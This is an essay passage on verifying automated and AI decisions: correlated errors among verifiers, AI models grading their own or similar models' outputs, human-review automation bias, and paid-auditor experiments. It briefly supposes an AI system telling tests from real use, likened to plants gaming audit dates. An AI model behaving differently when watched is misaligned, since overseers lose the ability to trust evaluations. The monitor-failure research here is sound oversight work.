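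Even with a perfect kernel, the formal statement might not express what people meant, a problem called the *specification gap*. De Millo and colleagues point out that the requirement for a program starts as an informal idea, so the step from the idea to a formal statement must be informal too. Maurer accepted the point and divided the work into a formal proof that the program meets its specification and an informal argument that the specification meets users' expectations, and both are needed. Commenting on his own *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. That judgement fits the specification gap, which limits what verification can establish but does not make verification useless.

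The reference manual for Lean describes a strict procedure for checking proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone first writes the statement in a trusted setting. Software then confirms that the submitted proof concerns exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes checks by several kernels. The manual lists the remaining assumptions, including that the logic is sound, that no single bug affects every kernel, and that the person who wrote the statement made no mistake.

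A statement can also be too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them, and the kernel will correctly accept a worthless proof. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) therefore separates three questions about AI-generated proofs: whether the proof is genuine, whether the statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) recommends writing formal proofs that people can read, because a step that departs from the expected reasoning can reveal a wrong definition.

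A benefits agency could use a similar design for monetary refusals. A program of a few hundred lines could check the arithmetic, and claimants' lawyers could read all of it. But if the legislature meant wages earned during a period and the program counts wages paid during it, every check would pass and some workers who were paid late would still lose their benefits.

De Millo and colleagues add that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. If one AI system wrote both the benefits software and the formal version of the law, the agency would be comparing the system's reading of the law with itself.

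### Outcomes the verifier does not control

A laboratory tests a balance by weighing a reference mass. If a 1,000-gram mass reads as 1,020 grams, the balance is wrong, however many experts have approved it. The reference mass also needs checking against a more accurate one, so instruments have a chain of checkers too. That chain ends at a unit of measurement fixed by agreement, which well-equipped laboratories can compare with their own standards.

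Other things can be tested against outcomes in a similar way. De Millo and colleagues note that nobody can deduce by logic that a bridge will stand, and that people trust the stress equations because they see bridges standing. They also mention SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals, which works if it produces the chemical. Programmers used the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm for years because it beat the original version in laboratory tests and field trials, long before anyone proved it was better.

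*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some checks are impossible without outside information. Suppose two situations leave identical records, but the system has kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

They give the example of a reference in a paper's bibliography. The author, title and year look equally convincing whether or not the cited work exists, and only a literature search can show whether it does. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a nonexistent work.

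The same is true of an employer missing from a wage file, which payslips can reveal but a second program reading the file cannot.

An outcome can end the chain only if the verifier can't control the outcome or how people record it. If an agency counted a refusal as correct whenever the claimant did not appeal, it could improve its score by making appeals harder. The outcome must also show whether the decision was correct, which no measurement does in disputes about good cause.

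### Several independent verifiers

Several imperfect verifiers may together deserve more trust than any one of them. Suppose two verifiers each miss a share *m* of errors, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The *m*² term is the share of errors that both verifiers would miss if their misses were unrelated, and the other term is the effect of *correlated error*. If each verifier misses 10% of errors, 1% of errors get past both when *r* = 0, and 5.5% do when *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 they miss the same 10%, so the second verifier catches nothing the first missed.

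Verifiers can make correlated errors without contact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) draws on an older theory of software failure in which some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 20% of wrongful refusals are hard to recognise, and each reviewer misses half of them but catches the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. Two reviewers working separately will still both miss the same quarter of the hard cases, which is 5% of all wrongful refusals. A third reviewer would reduce this to 2.5%, whereas three reviewers with unrelated misses would let through only 0.1%.

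Human programmers show the same pattern. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had independently written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Two checks that use different methods can miss fewer errors together than independent checks would, if one tends to catch what the other misses. A program that recomputes benefits will find arithmetic errors, and an investigator who phones former employers will find missing wages. If each misses 10% of errors and the correlation between their misses is −0.1, both miss only 0.1% of errors, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. An agency may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another reviewer of the same kind.

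Engineers have usually tried to secure independence by separating organisations. Ghanem describes three kinds in IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers:

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers did not help to build the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- *Managerial independence* means that an organisation separate from the developer decides what to examine and how.
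- *Financial independence* means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget.

Ghanem argues that organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots. Suppose a vendor uses an AI model to write benefits software, and the state hires an audit firm with its own staff, managers and budget. If the firm's tools use the same model, the training that made the model likely to write a certain mistake may also make it likely to overlook that mistake. Choosing another vendor's model may not solve the problem, because the two models may share a base or much of their training data. Researchers have measured correlated errors between some pairs of models. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that systems for building, defending and testing software fail together when they share a model, but says nobody has yet tested this directly.

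Ghanem proposes measuring independence instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. A tester divides the rate at which the verifier misses the builder's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If an audit tool misses 30% of the vendor's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. The calculation still requires ground truth about which of the vendor's outputs are wrong, and testers must repeat it whenever either model changes.

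A human reviewer may not be independent either. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that they form their own judgement before seeing it.

When independent verifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not reveal which. De Millo and colleagues describe American and Japanese mathematicians who announced contradictory results about the same object. Each group studied the other's proof but could not discredit it. A third group then obtained another proof, which supported the Americans.

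When verifiers agree, they may share a wrong idea of what is correct. Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification of what the code is meant to do can only check code against code. Using models from different companies reduces correlated error but does not supply that specification.

### Guardians who watch one another

Hurwicz was mainly concerned with guardians who break the rules on purpose. He shared the 2007 economics prize for work on mechanism design, which studies how rules can lead self-interested people to a desired result. He distinguished the game a law describes from the "true game", in which people can also act illegally. Enforcement succeeds when illegal actions are less attractive than legal ones.

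Several arrangements can work with a finite number of guardians. Some rules need no guard. For example, spikes at a car park slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Hurwicz also believes there are "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. Where there are none, voters can remove elected supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials. Those officials have authority over the voters, so the chain forms a loop. In the simplest version, one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

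Hurwicz says that this circle succeeds if watching makes the guards behave truthfully, but this assumes most of what we need to know. For example, a guard who would gain $10,000 by ignoring a fault but lose $50,000 if exposed does better by being honest only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. That chance may be 50% among honest colleagues but 5% among corrupt ones, so each guard has a reason to do as the others do, and either honesty or corruption can last. Hurwicz recognises the problem, noting that a normally law-abiding person may not benefit from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

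One of Hurwicz's examples shows how a corrupt arrangement can end. Members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors, so the people overseeing each level shared in the proceeds. Higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation that led to arrests. He thinks these officials acted out of self-interest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

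Mutual oversight therefore works only if guardians can detect misconduct, have the power to act on it, and gain more from exposing it than from hiding it. If a circle of guardians becomes corrupt, someone who does not profit from the corruption must be able to break the circle. Hurwicz does not claim that every society can meet these conditions, and he cites the American prohibition of alcohol as a rule that nobody enforced effectively.

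Voters can serve as the final check only if elections are free and they learn what has gone wrong. A worker whose employer is missing from the wage file may not realise that a refusal was unlawful, let alone blame an elected official for it. Having checkers watch one another also does little about honest mistakes. Three auditors who use the same faulty test can approve one another's work for years, so they still need to use different methods and test their work against outcomes they don't control.

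### Whether the last reference must be human

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement must remain part of any AI system that serves human purposes, even if software does all the routine checking. They call a point where information or authority enters the system from outside an *anchor*. They say people or human institutions must authorise the system's goals and any changes to them. Their argument combines mathematical results with a premise about authority, and the need for a human comes only from the premise.

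The proof about identical records shows that a monitor sometimes needs outside information. Li and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. Such a program could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which the mathematician Alan Turing proved impossible. They infer that some checking must happen while a system runs. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct when the earlier steps were correct, the chance that 13 steps are all correct is at least 51%. For 14 steps the guarantee falls to 49%, so a designer who wanted at least even odds that every step between checks is correct would check every 13 steps.

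None of these results requires a person to do the checking. A database search can show that a cited paper exists. In another of their examples, a coding agent must update one service but reaches it through an alias that might point to a different one. An authenticated identifier would show which service the agent changed. Neither a person nor a program could tell from the agent's record alone, because the proof does not assume that the monitor is a machine. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the impossibility result does not show that people can do what programs cannot. Where software can verify every output, they allow checks during operation to fall almost to zero.

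The case for ending the chain with people assumes that an AI system should pursue goals that people or their institutions have authorised. Software might accurately predict which unemployment rules voters would prefer, but that would not give it the authority to change the law. This political principle is reasonable, but it determines only who sets the standard and answers for it, not who checks each decision against it.

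Ghanem reaches a similar conclusion by asking what remains after software has done all the checking it can. People still have to decide what the system should do, answer for its risks and be able to stop it. None of these tasks requires a person to approve each action. Ghanem adds that the need for an accountable person depends on current law, which a country could change.

The argument therefore shows that humans must be responsible and must review the standard itself, but not that they must review every decision. The person who signs off still needs some practical ability to check, because otherwise they only take the blame. An official who answers for automated benefit decisions, for example, would need to be able to see the audit results, order further tests and suspend the system.

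Human review is harder to avoid when human judgement is the only available reference, as in disputes about good cause. People would have to judge a sample of these cases, though not all of them, to estimate how often the software was wrong. A legislature might still give every claimant the right to a human decision.

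## Experiments on AI systems that check other AI systems

Suppose a benefits agency uses one AI model to decide claims and a second to review the decisions. How much the review helps depends on how often the second model misses the first one's errors. Researchers began testing for this kind of overlap in errors among human programmers in the 1980s.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the majority answer wins. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which reports the experiment Ghanem cites, tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the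 researchers ran them on a million random inputs. Some versions failed on the same inputs. Poor programming does not explain these shared failures, since the versions were extremely reliable individually, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) noted in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

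*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. It tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test of 200 cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently.

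One geometric mistake caused most of the overlap. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would cover them.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. Average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, and no group failed more than 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 made the same mistake, about 31% of the groups would contain at least two of these programs, and just under 32% of the groups failed.

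*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from voting, in tests on 224 contest problems with twelve models and five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of that possible gain. Changing a model's instructions made little difference. No combination of models beat the best single model, which scored 0.98, so an agency with one strong model could do worse by letting weaker ones outvote it.

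Test results can also make errors look more independent than they are. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 34 faulty programs that failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same fault. They relied on the dimensions of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. The study left out the largest models. Its problems were short and precisely worded, which Nogueira and colleagues consider a best case for independence because real specifications are more ambiguous.

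### Judges that resemble what they judge

Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

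Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for how accurate those models really were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model to be 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Leaderboards often try to avoid favouritism by not letting a model judge itself, but this does not stop a judge from favouring closely related models.

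Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and also found that the errors of larger, more accurate ones were more highly correlated. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

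In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. Both results could be right, since the studies used different tasks, models and measures. An agency therefore cannot use two models' capabilities to infer how much their errors overlap.

### Models that check their own answers

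A checker and the system it checks are most alike when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

To test whether this happened only because the models accept almost anything, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced each one. They reported the results as *odds ratios*, which divide the odds that a verifier accepts its own wrong answers by the odds that it accepts other models' wrong answers. The odds are the chance that it accepts an answer divided by the chance that it rejects it. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. After they adjusted for how lenient each verifier was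 and how convincing each model's errors were, the six ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepted half of the other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepted 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 90%.

Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem, because models that answered again without seeing their first attempt repeated the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of the cases they had got wrong. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower test. For example, if the first answer places a lesion on the left and a second places it on the right, a fresh session checks only which side the lesion is on, without seeing either answer. Its observation then determines whether the first answer stands. In a trial, the test caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the correctly accepted ones.

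False acceptances do more damage when developers use the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, and at most 6% had been corrected. These rates may not apply to other work, because false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical images than on general ones.

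### When a second model helps

Song compared several ways of making a reviewer more independent. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, divided equally between code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Four kinds of independence were at issue:

- *Context independence* means that the reviewer cannot see the conversation that produced the work.
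- *Temporal independence* means that the reviewer has no memory of an earlier review.
- *Structural independence* means that the reviewer is not subordinate to the system that wrote the work.
- *Model independence* means that the reviewer is a different model.

The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and reports few other problems.

| Reviewer | What changes from the first row | F1 score |
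|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | (reference) | 28.6% |
| Same model, same session | Context | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in the same session | Context and time | 21.7% |
| Same model, as a sub-agent that sees the original request | Structure and information | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Model and information | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model and information | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Model and information | 32.3% |

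Only the repeated review differed significantly from the reference. A new session added little, and a different model seemed to help only if it was strong. The same model in a new session did best on code, while every review by a different model did better on the tutorials.

Combining reviews from different models had a clearer effect. One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The two models also missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. The original model missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, rather than the 65 they did.

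The experiment has serious weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but many of the original model's reviews were in English, so the program could have missed some of the errors that model found. Song did not check the matching by hand. Song also discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The benefit of a mixed pair is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

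Adding more judges has diminishing returns. If the errors of every pair among *n* judges have the same correlation *r*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, cites a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

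The same problem arises when one verifier marks several answers. Developers train models by having an automatic verifier mark a group of answers to the same question, and often assume its mistakes will average out. Xin studied about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions and found that the verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Eight verdicts therefore gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, although some of the correlation may reflect how difficult the questions were.

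### Sorting rules into checks and judgements

Before choosing a verifier, someone has to decide whether a fixed check can settle the question. A company whose AI agent must follow thousands of rules may want a model to make that decision. In *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), four models took 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU's AI Act and the rules for a deployed credit agent, and sorted them by whether a fixed check could settle them. For example, a few lines of code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

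Rhodes measured agreement between models with *kappa*, which allows for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each call half of the conditions checkable, they will agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement (kappa) was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text, where the models made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o wrongly sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge, while Llama-3.1 wrongly classified 37% of the judgements as checkable. GPT-4o's mistake wastes money, but Llama-3.1's is more dangerous because a program then approves actions that nobody has really assessed.

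On the credit agent's rules, every model leaned towards the dangerous mistake. GPT-4o made it in 71% of judgements, compared with 1% in regulatory text, and the other three models made it in 29% to 62%. Rhodes suggests these rules look mechanical because they name data fields. For example, one rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can easily read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only confirm what the agent had written.

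Having the four models vote was not enough to fix this. When all four called a condition in regulatory text checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but they unanimously identified only a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, they were right only 83% of the time, because they tended to make the same mistake.

Rhodes next compared each check with a reference judge, which was another AI model. A model wrote a program for each condition, and the condition counted as checkable if the program's verdicts matched the judge's. The programs that matched the judge best on the first set of cases also matched it best on new ones, with agreement rising from 30% to 77%. But the share of truly checkable conditions did not rise steadily with agreement. It was 55.6%, 75.0%, 62.8%, 62.3% and 79.1%.

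Even the last figure is less impressive than it looks, because for 16 of the 43 conditions it covers, the judge gave the same verdict in every case, which a program can match without testing anything. Two-thirds of the other 27 were checkable, hardly more than the 62% among all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. The reason is that a program and a judge can make the same mistake. If both approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict of interest, they will always agree, but whether the disclosure is adequate will still be a matter of judgement.

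Rhodes's remedy is to test how the program behaves. Take a rule that a firm must send a disclosure within three business days. The program has to pass four tests:

- It must do more than hand the whole question back to a model.
- It must read the dates from records that the agent cannot alter.
- Its verdict must be able to change when a tester changes the data, for instance by moving the sending date from day two to day five.
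- Its verdict must stay the same when the tester rewords the record without changing the facts.

Rhodes tried this on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records. The tests admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, whereas the unanimous vote had admitted 41, seven of them wrongly. The share of admitted conditions that were correct rose from 83% to 85%, but the number admitted fell by about half, and the result fell short of the target Rhodes had set. A program can also pass all four tests while checking only part of a rule, as happened with one program that covered only one of its rule's three clauses.

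The findings about the credit agent rest on only 24 conditions that needed judgement, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. A model supplied most of the reference labels for the regulatory text. When a person labelled 53 financial rules instead, the models again agreed poorly, but this time all of them leaned towards caution. The four models are also old. Rhodes, who works at the company Confidential Core AI, later added a small model trained to reason before answering, and it classified 92% of the credit agent's judgements as checkable. This gives reason to doubt that reasoning alone fixes the problem, but it is weak evidence about the strongest current models. For now, it would be safer for people to decide, before a system goes into use, which rules a program can settle.

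### Criteria that change during grading

People also have difficulty settling on the standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that builds automatic checks for a model's output. The model was asked to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in social media posts. The professionals marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

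Many participants changed their criteria as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs a bad mark just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

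This drift is a problem for anyone who measures a verifier against human grades, because early and late grades may reflect different standards. Drift can be an improvement, since people may not recognise a kind of error until they see it. But some of the criteria shifted to fit what the model happened to produce, and a verifier built on them would reflect the model's tendencies. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess earlier outputs after the criteria change. The study was small and each person took part in only one session, though Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time.

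A later experiment by Rhodes on models suggests that writing more detailed criteria in advance may not help much either. Rhodes gave the four models longer instructions with worked examples, and the share of AI Act conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the conditions in regulatory text where the new instructions had produced agreement, the models were right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where they had agreed without help. With a second set of examples, just as correct as the first, the figure was 76% instead of 58%. An agency that rewrote its guidance until its reviewers agreed could therefore wrongly take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

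### From experiments to live use

None of these experiments followed a verifier through months of real decisions, and the researchers chose the cases. Nogueira and colleagues, for instance, began with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy. This filtering is sensible when comparing models, but a benefits office can't discard its easy and hard claims, so it should not expect the same rates.

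An agency can discover through testing that two verifiers often fail together, but it cannot realistically prove that joint failures are very rare. If two verifiers each miss one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss one in a million. To show that the joint rate is below that, a tester would need about three million known errors with no joint misses, by the rule of three. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable.

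The verifier may also change after the test. The provider of one of Rhodes's four models withdrew the version he had used, so nobody can repeat his experiment exactly.

Most of the experiments also do not measure whether an official would act on the verdict. In live use, people also have time to learn what the tests look for. Ghanem warns that anyone who knows which cases a tester uses can tune a system to pass them, and recommends keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly.

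## Experiments on human reviewers and paid auditors

A human verifier may approve an error because a favourable verdict pays better, or because the error is hard to see. Changing how auditors are paid can reduce dishonesty, but it does little to help a reviewer who cannot recognise the error.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on dishonest verdicts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there that tested a new way to organise pollution audits. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

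Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, even though the formal safeguards were strict. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

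The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system with four changes and left 240 under the old one:

- *Random assignment:* the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- *Central pool:* auditors received their pay from a common fund instead of from the plant.
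- *Fixed fee:* every audit paid 45,000 rupees whatever it found, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- *Repeat measurements:* staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

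Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), but the true figure was about 59%. They reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit when only 14% were.

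About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system influence it heavily. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, puts the overall reduction at 28%, a figure that the article does not give.

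The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

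### Which change deserves the credit

Every plant under the new system received all of the changes, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed, though there is weaker evidence about two of them. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants fell throughout the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The bonus probably made reports more honest, but it started everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Repeat measurements also seem to matter by themselves, because auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after someone had unexpectedly rechecked one of their plants.

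In the second year of the trial, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the difference did not arise simply because the new system attracted better auditors. Higher income alone doesn't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on measurements at all its plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency, even if their measurements were repeated. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

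According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment and a fixed charge across the state in 2015. A reform with only those two parts might not achieve the 80% reduction. Local conditions helped too. 3ie, a funder of the research, points to Gujarat's history of court-supervised pollution control and to broad agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the old system was failing. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

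### Are emissions like AI behaviour?

A pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit, and a second technician can repeat the measurement at the same outlet. Some properties of AI systems can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that software wrongly refused 2% of monetary claims, another team can recompute the same claims. Software is in one way easier to recheck than a factory, because testers can rerun the same case on a saved copy of the system, whereas a factory's wastewater has changed by the time a second team arrives.

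Other questions about AI call for judgement, such as whether an answer is misleading or a safety precaution is adequate. Auditing carbon credits also takes judgement, because auditors must decide whether a project would have gone ahead without the money from selling credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) reports that bias among paid auditors is especially strong in this field because so many criteria are ambiguous. If two auditors disagree on such a question, it is hard to prove that either was dishonest, and therefore hard to tie pay to accuracy. The Gujarat result is therefore strongest as support for proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund when others can repeat the audit's measurements.

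Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI system that can tell a test from real use poses the same problem. Unannounced checks during normal operation would help in both cases.

### How often honest reviewers miss mistakes

The Gujarat auditors could take accurate readings when they had a reason to, but people who review AI recommendations may miss errors even when they want to find them. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such policies require. He argued that agencies should have to show evidence that human review works before they rely on it. Newer experiments provide some of that evidence.

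Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gases. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Reviewers caught 82% of miscopied figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count.

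Reviewers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more errors, probably because accepting took less work. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the increase in accepted errors.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. The bonus was small, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that the task's difficulty limited reviewers more than their effort did. This could explain the contrast with Gujarat, where auditors already knew how to do the work. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but also rejected more correct suggestions.

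Flawed AI advice can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest. The group given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower than the other group after statistical adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

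*Augmentation or erosion? (2026)*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged trust, although Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

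Reviewers may also fail to correct unfair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

### Time pressure and workload

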